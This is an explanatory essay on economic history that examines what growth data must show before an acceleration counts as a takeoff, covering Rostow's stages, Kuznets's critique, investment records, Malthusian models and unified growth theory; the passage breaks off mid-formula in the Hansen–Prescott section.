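# Takeoff in economic history: what growth data must show before a sudden acceleration counts as a transition

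## What do economists measure when they speak of growth?

In economic history, a takeoff is a relatively short period in which an economy passes from little or no growth to sustained growth. The usual example is the Industrial Revolution, when Britain adopted steam power, machinery and factory work between about 1760 and 1830. The American economist W. W. Rostow popularized the term, spelled "take-off", around 1960. Economic historians have disagreed ever since about whether Britain, or anywhere else, went through one.

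Much of the disagreement concerns figures that scholars estimated long afterwards, because no office in medieval or eighteenth-century England calculated national income. They worked from tax rolls, manor accounts, parish registers and customs books, and their annual estimates for England now reach back to 1270. A takeoff ought to have left some mark in these figures, but it is hard to say which mark. People in rich countries have many times the income of their ancestors in 1700, so growth must have sped up at some point. However, a slow acceleration over three centuries would lead to that result just as well as a sudden one. Whether a pattern counts as a takeoff can depend on choices that a researcher makes before looking at any evidence: what to measure, between which years, and on what kind of chart.

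### Growth rates and compounding

The growth rate of a quantity is its percentage change over some period, usually a year. Each year's growth adds to the base for the next, so growth compounds, and a long-run average has to allow for this. If a quantity goes from Y₀ to Y₁ in n years, its compound annual growth rate is

g = (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1/n) − 1

which is the constant rate that would carry it from one value to the other. The worked example in CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale*, a textbook chapter, is China, where output per head rose from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010. That is a rise of 814 per cent. Dividing 814 by fifty gives 16.28 per cent a year, which is badly wrong. The compound rate is 4.52 per cent.

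The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate, roughly 70 divided by the rate in per cent. The shortcut assumes steady growth. For China it gives 15.5 years, but the first doubling after 1960 took 22 years and the next took 13.

| Growth per year | Level after 50 years (start = 1) | Level after 500 years (start = 1) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 1.015 | 1.16 | about 2,300 years |
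| 0.2% | 1.11 | 2.7 | about 350 years |
| 1% | 1.64 | 145 | 70 years |
| 2% | 2.7 | about 20,000 | 35 years |

All four rates have historical counterparts. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, estimates that American output per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. For Britain, Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimated trend growth of 1.03 per cent a year after 1822, average growth of 0.2 per cent from 1270 to 1770, and growth of 0.03 per cent before 1663. The margin of error for that last estimate includes zero.

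The growth rate in the bottom row can also be projected backwards. If incomes had always grown at 2 per cent a year, someone who earns $50,000 today would have had an ancestor living on $2.50 a year five centuries ago, which is too little to survive on. Growth at modern rates must therefore be recent, though this calculation doesn't show how it began.

A compound average uses only the first and last values, so very different histories can share the same one. At 0.2 per cent a year, British output per head rose about 2.7-fold between 1270 and 1770. Crafts and Mills fitted a more detailed model to those centuries, in which trend growth before 1663 adds up to about 12 per cent. The Black Death, which killed nearly half the population from 1348, left output per head about 40 per cent higher. Economists call this kind of one-time jump a level shift, because the series afterwards grows at its old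 rate. Growth of 0.84 per cent a year from 1663 to 1707 adds 44 per cent, and growth of 0.27 per cent a year from then until 1770 adds another 19 per cent. Compounded, these gains also produce a 2.7-fold rise, although trend growth was not 0.2 per cent a year in any of the periods.

Moving the starting date also changes the average. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* puts growth per head at 0.13 per cent a year from 1086 to 1700. *British economic growth*, which starts in 1270, puts it at 0.20 per cent up to 1700. Both give 0.48 per cent for 1700 to 1870. Growth after 1700 was therefore nearly four times as fast as before if measured from 1086, but less than two and a half times as fast if measured from 1270, a difference that comes entirely from the Middle Ages.

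### The logarithmic scale

On an ordinary chart, equal distances represent equal amounts. Growth of 1 per cent raises a line by 1 from a base of 100 and by 10 from a base of 1,000, so steady growth looks as if it is accelerating, as Marginal Revolution University's *Growth Rates Are Crucial* explains. A quantity that had grown at 2 per cent a year for a thousand years would appear as a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. If the chart included another century of the same growth, the climb would appear to start a century later.

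A logarithmic scale, also called a ratio scale, removes this illusion. Equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so that the step from 1,000 to 2,000 is as tall as the step from 2,000 to 4,000. If a quantity grows at a constant rate g, then after t years

log Y = log Y₀ + t × log(1 + g)

which is the equation of a straight line. The steeper the line, the faster the growth. A change in the growth rate appears as a bend, and a level shift as a step with the same slope on either side. Gradual acceleration appears as a curve with no corner in it.

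The scale matters for the kind of graph in which many students first see long-run growth. *Fruit of the Boom* (2026), a teaching essay from the St. Louis Fed, a branch of the American central bank, graphs British output per head from 1000 to 1995. It describes close to eight centuries of stagnation, followed by a doubling by 1900 and a further tenfold rise. On an ordinary scale, the top of such a graph is twenty times the level of 1700. A doubling of income between 1200 and 1700 would take up one fortieth of the graph's height, and a reader could hardly tell it from no growth.

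Even on a logarithmic scale, judging growth as fast or slow requires a standard. *Long term economic growth rates* (2026), from the statistics blog freerangestats.info, draws a straight line from a country's output per head in 1900 to its latest value and compares the actual series with that line. The British series shows a poor recovery from the First World War and then faster growth until the early 2000s. The method is useful for looking at a century, but a slump or boom in the first or last year would tilt the line.

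### Output, output per head, wages and productivity

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Economists value this output at fixed prices to obtain real GDP, so that inflation does not count as growth. Dividing real GDP by the population gives output per head, the usual measure in debates about takeoff.

Total output can grow for millennia while output per head does not. DeLong, in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, puts technical progress before 1500 at about 5 per cent a century and population growth at about 10 per cent, and argues that population growth used up the gains from better techniques. At 10 per cent a century, population rises about seventyfold between 3000 BC and AD 1500. Total output must have risen on a similar scale, though by DeLong's account a typical person in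 1500 lived not much better than one in the first cities.

An economy can increase output without much higher productivity by adding hours of work as well as people. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) puts British GDP growth between 1800 and 1830 at 1.62 per cent a year and growth in total hours worked at 1.33 per cent. Output per hour therefore rose by only 0.29 per cent a year, even in the middle of the Industrial Revolution.

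The real wage is the money wage divided by the price of a basket of goods, so it measures what a worker's pay can buy. It is especially useful because records of wages and prices survive from the thirteenth century onwards. But it can diverge from output per head for a long time. In *GDP per capita or Real Wages?*, Angeles examined eighteenth-century England, where the evidence for both measures is fairly solid. Over the century, GDP rose by 129 per cent and population by 66 per cent, so output per head rose by 37 per cent. Four of the five wage series that Angeles compared rose by only about 5 per cent, and the fifth fell.

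The two measures are linked, because total pay is a share of total income. Leaving aside changes in relative prices,

real wage = labour's share of income × output per head ÷ labour supplied per head

Wages lag behind output per head if landlords and owners of capital take a larger share of income, or if each person works more, since the same pay then covers more hours. A rise in the price of food relative to other goods also hurts workers, who spend much of their income on food. Angeles estimated that longer hours alone would have cut the century's wage growth from 37 to about 10 per cent, and that the shift in income away from labour alone would have cut it to 28 per cent. Together, the two changes give a predicted rise of 2.1 per cent, close to the rise in the wage records. Relative prices seem to have mattered little.

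The fit is good, but the inputs are uncertain. The figures for hours worked, 2,576 a year in 1760 and 3,328 in 1800, come from Hans-Joachim Voth's study of witness statements in court cases. Angeles had no comparable figure for 1700, so assumed that hours did not change between 1700 and 1760. Angeles also used the income of everyone below the richest tenth as a stand-in for labour's share. Crafts, who preferred a different series, warns that historical estimates of hours are not very reliable.

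Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined inputs of labour, land and capital. Its growth is whatever growth of output remains after subtracting the growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of income. Crafts used two inputs, with a weight of 0.4 on capital and 0.6 on hours. Capital grew by 1.59 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, so the sum is

1.62 − (0.4 × 1.59) − (0.6 × 1.33) = 0.19 per cent a year

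Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, explain that this number, often read as the pace of invention, also includes gains from specialisation and better-connected markets, and the effect of any input the researcher left out. New farmland, for instance, looks like technical progress if land is missing from the calculation. The number also includes measurement errors. If a later scholar lowers the estimate of output growth by one percentage point, estimated productivity growth also falls by one point.

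The date at which growth began depends on the measure used. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) sets out the range for England and its neighbours. English real wages rose a great deal between 1300 and 1450 but fell back by 1600, and they show no upward trend before about 1800. Scholars who rely on the share of people living in towns see Western Europe pulling ahead from about 1500, while annual estimates of output per head rise slowly from their start in 1270. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated total factor productivity from the way wages responded as population fell and recovered. They found no growth before 1600, then about 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860, or roughly 0.2 and 0.5 per cent a year. The case that England took off around 1800 is therefore much easier to make with wages than with productivity.

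### Annual series and benchmark years

All these figures are estimates, and it matters how many separate estimates a line on a chart is based on. In an annual reconstruction, scholars try to estimate each year from that period's own records. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, describes how a team did this for England. For farming, they multiplied the acreage of each crop by its yield, using manor accounts for the Middle Ages, inventories of dead farmers' goods for the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, and farm account books after that. They estimated iron output from a list of blast furnaces and the years each was working, and tin output from the duties that producers paid. They then weighted the sectors, added them up and divided by population. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population, and revised the sector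 weights only about every fifty years.

Where records are thinner, economists estimate farm output from the demand for food, which they calculate from population, wages and prices. They then use the share of people living in towns as a proxy for the share of output from outside farming. Because these estimates are partly built from wages, a GDP series of this type is a poor independent check on the wage record.

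Benchmark estimates cover only a few years, often centuries apart, and charts join them with a line. The best-known set, published by Angus Maddison in 2001, covered the whole world. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, call it a breakthrough but note that much of it consisted of "controlled conjectures", several of them at or near $400 a head, the level of bare subsistence. Maddison's successors have since replaced many of the early benchmarks. According to Our World in Data (2025), the database now includes all available annual estimates for the years before 1820, where it used to have one per half-century. Gaps remain for many countries, and a freerangestats.info chart marks each observation for China with a dot so that readers can see which parts of the line are interpolated.

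Drawing a line between distant estimates can make a brief jump look like sustained growth. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line between two benchmark years means constant growth, whatever happened in between, and the growth rate can change only in a benchmark year. If a plague raises output per head by 40 per cent within a few years, but the nearest estimates are a century apart, the chart will show a hundred years of growth at 0.34 per cent a year. That is faster than the trend Crafts and Mills found for Britain between 1707 and 1822. An assumed growth rate can also rule out an acceleration. Maddison had no direct estimates of English output before 1700 and, as Angeles points out, assumed that the eighteenth-century growth rate also held for the two previous centuries. No test on those numbers could therefore find an acceleration in 1700.

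## What did Rostow mean by a take-off, and did the record bear him out?

Rostow proposed the take-off when economists had very few income estimates for the years before industrialisation. According to *Historical growth modelling*, he first defined it in a 1952 book as an increase in the volume and productivity of investment that leads to a sustained rise in real income per head. He developed the idea in a 1955 working paper, *The take-off into self-sustained growth*, and a 1956 journal article with the same title. In the article, the take-off is a period of two or three decades in which an economy and its society change in ways that make later growth "more or less automatic".

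Rostow's definition requires both a rapid acceleration and growth that then continues without a new stimulus. An economy could meet only one of these requirements, either by accelerating within twenty years and then slowing down, or by reaching lasting growth too gradually for anyone to identify the decade when it began.

### Stages, conditions and dates

In *The Five Stages of Growth*, Rostow (1960) sorted all societies into five stages. In the first, the traditional society, output per head can rise and fall with harvests, wars and new crops, but it has a ceiling because people do not apply science systematically. In the second, the preconditions for take-off develop as banks appear, trade widens, and a national government gains power over regional landowners. The take-off is the third stage. In the fourth, a "drive to maturity" of about forty years, modern techniques spread to the rest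 of the economy. The fifth is an age of mass consumption, in which most families have cars and household appliances.

The book's formal definition of the take-off, which Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, quotes, has three conditions. All of them must hold:

- Productive investment rises from about 5 per cent or less of national income to over 10 per cent. This means net investment, which leaves out the replacement of worn-out capital.
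- One or more substantial manufacturing sectors grow at a high rate.
- A political, social and institutional framework exists, or quickly emerges, that exploits the expansion and gives growth "an on-going character".

Rostow attributed much of the take-off to fast-growing industries, which he called leading sectors. Their owners reinvest a large part of their profits, and their factories need workers, services and supplies, which creates business for other firms. Rostow (1959), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, named cotton textiles as the leading sector in Britain, railways in the United States, France, Germany, Canada and Russia, and timber and railways in Sweden. But he also thought that every sector eventually slows down, so capital has to move into new ones. He gave the take-off about two decades because the economy had to show that it could suffer a shock, redirect its investment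 and resume growth. Nobody can therefore be sure of a take-off while it is happening.

*The Take-Off* (1991), a reprint of the book's fourth chapter, traces the start of most take-offs to a sharp stimulus, such as a political revolution, a new technology or a jump in export prices. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802 and gave approximate dates for twelve other countries. France and Belgium took off between the early 1830s and 1860, the United States in 1843–60, Germany in 1850–73, Sweden in 1868–90 and Japan in 1878–1900. Russia and Canada followed in the quarter-century before 1914, Argentina and Turkey in the 1930s, and India and China in the 1950s.

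### From investment to growth

The figures of 5 and 10 per cent come from a simple formula, which economists know as the Harrod–Domar model. Let s be the share of national income that goes into net investment, and let k be the capital-output ratio, the amount of extra capital needed to produce one extra unit of output a year. Then

growth of output = s / k

and growth of output per head is roughly s / k minus the growth rate of population.

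Rostow assumed a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and population growth of 1 to 1.5 per cent a year. On these assumptions, an economy has to invest between 3.5 and 5.25 per cent of its income to keep income per head from falling. If it invests 5 per cent and its population grows by 1.25 per cent a year, output grows by 1.4 per cent a year and output per head by about 0.2 per cent. If it invests 10 per cent, output grows by 2.9 per cent and output per head by 1.6 per cent. Doubling the investment rate would therefore cut the time income per head takes to double from about 350 years to 44.

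This assumes that k stays the same. If better machines and organisation lowered it from 3.5 to 2.5, output growth would rise from 1.4 to 2 per cent a year with investment still at 5 per cent, so growth can accelerate without Rostow's first condition. Higher investment can also fail to raise growth if the new capital produces little. Easterly (2005), in *Reliving the '50s*, reports that the governments of 22 African countries spent $342 billion on public investment between 1970 and 1994, while income per head did not grow. This figure is a total, not a share of income, so it doesn't test the 10 per cent threshold directly, but it shows how weak the link between investment and growth can be.

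If k really were constant, faster growth would require more investment as a matter of arithmetic. The rise in the investment rate in the first condition would then be the same event as the acceleration it was meant to explain. Rostow acknowledged this in the 1959 article, where he called the 10 per cent definition "essentially tautological" and warned that it should not hide the wider changes that growth required.

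Other economists thought Rostow was wrong about the role of investment. Hagen (1959), in *Economic Structure and Economic Growth*, argued that technological progress was the central feature of growth, and suspected that even very poor countries could save enough to begin. Albert Fishlow of Berkeley, whose review Deaver summarises, found two theories of the take-off in Rostow's work, one about national saving and one about leading sectors. Rostow moved between them without explaining how they were related or when one was the better guide.

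The two theories can give different answers. An industry that makes up 5 per cent of the economy and grows by 10 per cent a year adds only half a percentage point to national growth. It could transform a region and barely show in the national figures. Fishlow preferred the leading-sector theory, but disputed Rostow's use of it for the United States. The railways, the supposed leading sector, had drawn on earlier industrial growth. American firms began to build locomotives soon after the railways arrived because machinery makers were already supplying textile mills and steamboats.

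### Kuznets's criteria for a stage

The International Economic Association held a conference on the take-off at Konstanz, Germany, in 1960 and published the papers in 1963. Rostow's most important critic there was Simon Kuznets, a Harvard economist who had pioneered the measurement of national income. Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what separates modern growth from older kinds. His own list of features included a high and sustained rise in output per head, usually with fast population growth, a shift of people into industry and towns, and a rise in the share of output that goes into new capital. Kuznets therefore accepted that investment rates had risen, but he doubted that they had doubled within Rostow's two decades.

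Kuznets also set out what any theory of stages must provide. In Deaver's summary there are five requirements:

1. A stage has features that researchers can test against evidence, and that all growing economies, or an important group of them, share.
2. These features, at least in combination, occur in no other stage.
3. The theory explains how the stage develops out of the one before.
4. It also explains how the stage leads to the next.
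5. It states which economies it covers.

Rostow's take-off did badly on the second requirement. His 1959 article places a technological revolution in agriculture among the preconditions, but the 1960 chapter describes new farming techniques spreading during the take-off itself. Investment didn't clearly separate the stages either. Rostow allowed that a country that had to build railways and ports early might invest more than 5 per cent before its take-off, and named Canada and Argentina as examples. The historian J. H. van Stuijvenberg found no essential difference between the take-off and the next stage, the drive to maturity, since growth continued from one into the other without a break.

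Rostow's third condition was hard to test. He required a framework that exploits the impulses to expansion and makes growth continue, and Kuznets objected that this defines the framework by its effect. No country could contradict the condition, because if growth stopped, the right institutions must have been missing. To make it testable, a researcher would have to name particular laws or institutions and look for them before knowing how the economy turned out.

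Rostow took most of his nineteenth-century examples from countries that went on to become rich. Features that these countries shared may have been just as common in countries that stayed poor. *Application of W. W. Rostow's Stages of Growth Theory to Economic Development* (Gigler, 2025) has the same limit. It compares Japan and South Korea and turns the stages into a checklist, with concrete items for the take-off such as investment above 10 per cent and a duration of about twenty years. But both countries are famous successes, and testing whether the items make a difference would require a country that failed.

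### The investment record

The first condition was the easiest to check. Kuznets collected long-run investment figures from scholars in several countries. The figures covered seven of the thirteen countries whose take-offs Rostow had dated, and Deaver compares them with Rostow's dates.

| Country | Rostow's take-off | Net investment as a share of national product |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1783–1802 | 4% in 1700–40, 5.5% in 1740–70 and 6.5% in 1770–1800 (England and Wales); 10% only in 1860–69 |
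| United States | 1843–60 | No figures before 1869 |
| Germany | 1850–73 | 8.4% in 1851–60; 11.6% in 1871–80 |
| Sweden | 1868–90 | About 5.5% in the 1860s; 10% only in the 1930s |
| Japan | 1878–1900 | 6.7% in 1887–96; 10% only after the First World War |
| Canada | 1896–1914 | Rose much as Rostow's theory suggests |
| Argentina | From 1935 | Well above 10% in 1900–30, except during the First World War; below 10% in the 1930s and the Second World War; 11.5% in the decade after 1945 |

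Britain is the most informative case because its figures begin more than eighty years before the supposed take-off and continue long after it. The investment rate more than doubled, but this took over a century. Although the average for 1770–1800 could hide a jump in the 1790s, the rate cannot have stayed above 10 per cent, because it was still below that level half a century later. On Rostow's own assumptions, the rise of one percentage point between 1740–70 and 1770–1800 would have raised annual output growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

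The Swedish and Japanese figures also count against the threshold, but less strongly. Sweden's estimates included the replacement of old capital, and the net figures assume that 60 per cent of the total was new. A different percentage would change the date at which Sweden reached 10 per cent. Japan's series starts nine years into its take-off and may miss an early rise, but the rate remained well short of 10 per cent. The United States provides no test, and Germany is harder to judge than Sweden or Japan because its investment rate was already 8.4 per cent when the figures begin. A doubling might have started earlier, but the process would then have taken longer than Rostow's dates allow.

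Argentina's investment rate had passed 10 per cent decades before its take-off, and was below that level in the years when the take-off was supposed to begin. Only Canada clearly fits Rostow's account, but even this case is awkward for him because he had listed Canada as a country where investment might exceed 5 per cent before the take-off.

Kuznets concluded that the figures showed neither a doubling of investment during the take-off periods nor the sharp acceleration of national product that such a doubling implied. But he called the evidence inconclusive, and his income data were thin. Broadberry points out that even in a 1966 book, Kuznets had income estimates from before 1850 for only Britain, the United States and France, and from before 1839 for Britain alone. For most countries, then, he could not compare growth before and after the supposed take-off.

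Hagen had already suggested in 1959 that take-offs might look sudden because earlier statistics were missing. If a country's records begin only when its industry is already growing, they omit the slow build-up, and growth seems to start from nothing. The long British investment series is consistent with this explanation. Later income estimates are too, in one respect, since Crafts and Mills date the rise in Britain's trend growth to 1822, twenty years after Rostow's take-off had ended.

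Rostow still defended his position in *Coda*, his reflections on the debate as of 1990, arguing that Kuznets had changed his mind in a 1971 book on the growth of nations. Kuznets had earlier seen no clear line between the preconditions and the take-off, had thought the data too weak to show a large rise in investment, and had insisted on studying growth through national totals instead of leading sectors. According to Rostow, Kuznets modified all three positions in the book and also accepted that the start of modern growth could be dated, giving dates for eight countries that were "quite consistent" with Rostow's own.

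If two scholars with different methods place the start of modern growth in about the same decades, something probably did change then. But a starting date is little evidence of how fast the change was. Growth could begin in the 1780s and take eighty years to reach its full rate, as British investment did. Kuznets's dates also don't show that growth, once started, would sustain itself.

### Gerschenkron's great spurt

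Alexander Gerschenkron, a Russian-born economic historian at Harvard, also believed that industrialisation could begin suddenly, but he expected this only in some countries. In essays collected in 1962 as *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, he argued that a backward country was likely to industrialise in a "great spurt", a sudden jump in the growth of manufacturing output. He expected sharper spurts in more backward countries.

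Gerschenkron argued that a latecomer could adopt, within a few years, machines and methods that had taken Britain generations to develop. To use them, it had to build large plants, often in several industries at once, which took more capital than its own merchants and manufacturers could supply. Large banks provided the capital in Germany, and the state provided it in Russia, where the population was too poor to support such banks. Because a country that lacked one precondition might find a substitute, Gerschenkron rejected a fixed list of them.

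Industrial growth jumped visibly in his main examples. Russian industry grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1890s. His own index of Italian industrial output grew by 0.3 per cent a year between 1888 and 1896 and by 6.7 per cent a year between 1896 and 1908.

Gerschenkron's version of discontinuity is in some ways easier to test than Rostow's. It concerns one measurable series, and it could be proved wrong, for instance if backward countries turned out to have started industrialising as smoothly as advanced ones. Slow growth in eighteenth-century Britain does not contradict it, because Britain had no country to catch up with. But Gerschenkron had no single measure of backwardness, and he explained away some results that did not fit. He thought Italy's spurt was too weak for so backward a country and blamed, among other things, badly designed tariffs and labour unrest. A spurt in manufacturing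 may also barely change national income while industry is small, so it is not by itself a takeoff in output per head.

### What later economists kept

An encyclopedia entry, *take-off point*, calls Rostow's theory "widely discredited" but notes that the term is still used. The claim that growth becomes automatic has few defenders. M. Kant, an economist at Manchester whom Deaver cites, raised a difficulty within the theory in 1962, asking why businessmen would invest heavily in new industries just as the old leading sectors were sliding into depression. Investors usually become more cautious at such times. Unless the state stepped in, Kant could see nothing in Rostow's account that would restart the economy.

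The United States provides the best evidence for Rostow. *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, a 2016 Minneapolis Fed essay that proposes an updated theory of stages, shows American income per head staying close to a trend of 1.8 per cent growth a year since 1875, apart from the Depression and the Second World War. Growth this steady can still depend on things that need constant renewal, such as research and schooling, rather than being automatic. The essay also keeps Rostow's idea that each stage calls for different policies, and if growth depends on the right policies, it can stop.

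In poorer countries it often has. Easterly found that 11 of the 28 poorest countries in 1985 had not been among the poorest fifth in 1950. He also found few takeoffs anywhere after 1950. The most plausible ones were in Asia, and they did not coincide with the surges of aid and investment that Rostow's theory had led governments to expect.

Kuznets's demand for evidence lasted better. In his 1971 Nobel lecture, he again described modern growth by its "observed and empirically testable characteristics". Later researchers have mostly followed him, setting numerical rules for how fast an economy must grow and for how many years.

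## How does a move from stagnation to growth differ from a change in the growth rate?

Income per head can rise quickly for twenty or thirty years after a plague, during a trade boom or at the start of industrialisation. Fast growth therefore can't identify a takeoff without evidence from the years before and after it. Most arguments about takeoffs are about which of four shapes the income series has, and each shape suggests a different kind of cause.

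### Four patterns on a logarithmic chart

In these formulas, y is income per head, t is time in years and T is the date of a change. The logarithms are natural, so the slope of the line is very nearly the annual growth rate.

| Pattern | Formula for log y | Sketch on a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | a + gt before T; a + d + gt from T onwards | Two parallel lines with a step between them |
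| One positive rate to another | a + g₁t before T; a + g₁T + g₂(t − T) from T onwards | A rising line that bends at T and then climbs more steeply |
| Stagnation to growth | a before T; a + g(t − T) from T onwards | A flat line that turns upwards at T |
| Continuously rising rate | a + g₀t + ½ct², with c above zero | A curve that steepens all the way, with no corner |

A level shift has a one-time cause, such as the Black Death, a conquest of farmland or the removal of internal tolls. Such an event changes how much people can produce, or how many people share the output, but not how quickly they improve their methods. The shift can look like a takeoff while it is under way. If income per head rises by 40 per cent over twenty years, it grows by 1.7 per cent a year, which is close to the modern American rate. Only the growth rate over the following decades shows that the old rate has returned.

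A rise from one positive growth rate to a higher one suggests that whatever raised income before T continued to do so afterwards, but more strongly. Historians might then look for larger markets or more inventors. If growth starts from zero, its source may have been missing before T, or it may have been present while something cancelled its effect on income. In the second case, historians would need to explain how that obstacle disappeared, and invention itself may not have changed.

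A rise in annual growth from 0.2 to 1.2 per cent looks much like a rise from zero to 1 per cent, so telling them apart takes a precise estimate for the earlier period. The ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one is a poor guide. Growth that reaches 1 per cent has increased twentyfold if the earlier rate was 0.05 per cent and a hundredfold if it was 0.01 per cent. Yet over a century, those earlier rates add only 5 and 1 per cent to income.

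If the growth rate rises continuously, there is no particular date of acceleration to explain. The likely cause is feedback, in which a larger or richer population has more ideas and those ideas speed up growth. In the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so that output would become infinite at a finite date.

Comparing average growth over two long periods can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from a sudden jump. Suppose growth rises evenly from zero in 1600 to 1.2 per cent a year in 1900. It averages 0.3 per cent before 1750 and 0.9 per cent afterwards, so it seems to triple in 1750 even though it rose steadily throughout. Shorter periods reveal the difference. The averages for successive 75-year periods are 0.15, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.05 per cent, whereas a single jump in 1750 would give 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9.

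Even a clear pattern in the growth data can be consistent with several causes. Hans-Joachim Voth points out in the UBS Center's *How growth emerged from stagnation* (2025) that each country has had only one Industrial Revolution, and that scholars still disagree about what started the move out of stagnation.

### How output can grow while income stands still

In 1798, the English economist Thomas Malthus published the best-known account of an obstacle that cancels growth. Galor and Weil reduce it to two assumptions in *From Malthusian Stagnation to Modern Growth*. The first is that some input, such as land, is in fixed supply, so each extra worker adds less output than the last. The second is that population grows faster when living standards are higher.

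In the simplest version that Bouscasse and colleagues use, output is

Y = A · Z^α · L^(1−α)

where A is productivity, Z is land, L is labour and α measures how strongly output depends on land. Dividing by L gives income per head:

y = A · (Z / L)^α

Since the amount of land never changes,

growth of y = growth of A − α × growth of L

Population, for its part, responds to income:

growth of L = ω + γ × log y

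with γ above zero and ω a constant. Now suppose that productivity begins to grow. Income per head rises, so population grows faster. That leaves less land for each worker and slows the rise in income. The adjustment ends when

growth of A = α × growth of L

and income per head is constant again. From then on output keeps rising, but population growth uses up the gains, as DeLong argued for the period before 1500.

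Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the change in English wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s, on either side of the Black Death, and got 0.7. In figures that the economist Michael Kremer used, world population grew by 0.6 per cent a decade from 1200 to 1500. Productivity must then have grown by 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.4 per cent a decade. Over the three centuries this adds up to 13 per cent more productivity and 20 per cent more people and output, with no change in income per head.

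A test on total output does not test a claim about income per head, because output can accelerate when only population growth has risen. Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, used Maddison's figures to calculate that world output grew by 0.15 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.32 per cent between 1500 and 1820. A test on total output might well find an acceleration around 1500. Yet income per head grew by about 0.05 per cent a year in both periods, so the faster growth in output came from population. In China, population rose from 103 million to 381 million between 1500 and 1820 while income stayed at roughly $600 a head, so total output increased 3.7-fold. Maddison's benchmarks are highly conjectural, so these figures illustrate the point better than they prove it.

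Flat income does not prove that productivity stood still. Comparing incomes in years with similar populations is a better guide. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that the English population and real wage were almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300. If productivity had risen in between, the same number of workers on the same land should have earned more.

Faster productivity growth does have one lasting effect in this model, which is to raise the level at which wages settle:

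log of long-run real wage = (growth of A) / (α × γ) + constant

In a version that allows for changes in the number of days people worked, the estimates are 0.49 for α and 0.09 for γ. Productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would then eventually double the real wage. The adjustment has a half-life of 116 years, the time wages take to cover half the distance. Wages would rise by about 41 per cent in that time, or 0.3 per cent a year, and then more and more slowly. For a century or more such an economy would seem to have left stagnation, although it was only going through a very gradual level shift. Bouscasse and colleagues think this could account for long periods of prosperity such as those of ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age.

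It is uncertain how strongly population growth responded to income. If days worked did not change, the estimate of γ, which measures this response, is 0.03. At that value, the 161 per cent rise in English real wages between 1270 and 1440 would have added about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth. The 95 per cent credible interval, which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the model is right, runs from −0.06 to 0.12. Because it includes zero, this version does not establish that the Malthusian feedback operated at all. If days worked are allowed to vary, the interval is 0.05 to 0.14, but scholars dispute the figures for days worked.

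An economy can also escape stagnation without faster invention if land becomes less important to production. During the Industrial Revolution, coal-fired steam engines increasingly replaced horses and firewood, which need land. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that α, which measures land's importance, fell from 0.54 before 1760 to 0.29 by 1860. Allowing for this fall, they estimate that productivity grew by 5 per cent a decade in the early nineteenth century. Holding α constant raises that estimate to 16 per cent. Some of the apparent burst of invention may therefore have been a decline in the importance of land.

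### Galor's three regimes

Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, calls his approach unified growth theory because one model has to produce both the long stagnation and the growth that followed. Galor and Weil distinguished three regimes by how income per head behaved and how it affected population growth.

| Regime | Income per head | Effect of higher income on population growth |
|---|---|---|
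| Malthusian | Roughly constant | Raises it |
| Post-Malthusian | Grows, but more slowly than in the modern regime | Raises it |
| Sustained growth | Grows steadily | Lowers it |

Faster technological progress ends the Malthusian regime. The post-Malthusian regime ends with the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that began in most of Western Europe in the late nineteenth century.

The theory links the regimes through education. A larger population produces more ideas, and better techniques support a larger population, so technology advances a little faster in each era. For most of history, the advance was too slow to make schooling worth its cost. Once the pace passes some threshold, people need education to cope with new techniques, and parents begin to pay for it. Educated children then speed up technology further. At first, higher incomes also allow families to have more children,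 so population and income per head grow together. As the return to education keeps rising, parents have fewer children and spend more on each, so population growth stops absorbing most of the gains.

In Galor's model, the economy at first returns to the same low income after every disturbance. Population and technology slowly build up until this low-income equilibrium eventually disappears, and income begins to climb. Galor rejects the idea that a single outside shock ended stagnation, because productivity rose only gradually during the Industrial Revolution. Galor (2025), in an article also titled *Unified Growth Theory*, describes the transition as happening "gradually yet swiftly" and compares it to a kettle on a steady flame, where the water shows no visible change until it boils.

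This makes the theory hard to test on timing, since an acceleration over either thirty or a hundred years would fit the phrase. In a time series, the theory implies a nearly flat line that steepens over some decades, not necessarily with a sharp corner. It makes clearer predictions about population growth, which should first rise along with income growth and later fall while income continues to grow. In Western Europe, income per head grew by 0.15 per cent a year in 1500–1820 and 0.95 per cent in 1820–70. Population growth rose from 0.26 to about 0.7 per cent over the same periods, then declined towards the end of the nineteenth century. This sequence fits the theory, although Galor and Weil built the theory to explain it. Ron Nielsen, a critic of Galor, denies that the data contain separate regimes at all.

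### Hansen and Prescott's two technologies

The model in *Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott, 1998) produces the same transition without any change in education. In the model, people can make the same good in two ways. The Malthus technology, which stands for family farms, uses land, labour and capital. The Solow technology, named after the growth economist Robert Solow, stands for factories and uses only labour and capital. The productivity of each grows at its own constant rate from the beginning.

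Nobody opens a factory while factories would make a loss. They become profitable once

factory productivity > (r / θ)^θ × (w / (1 − θ))^(1−θ)

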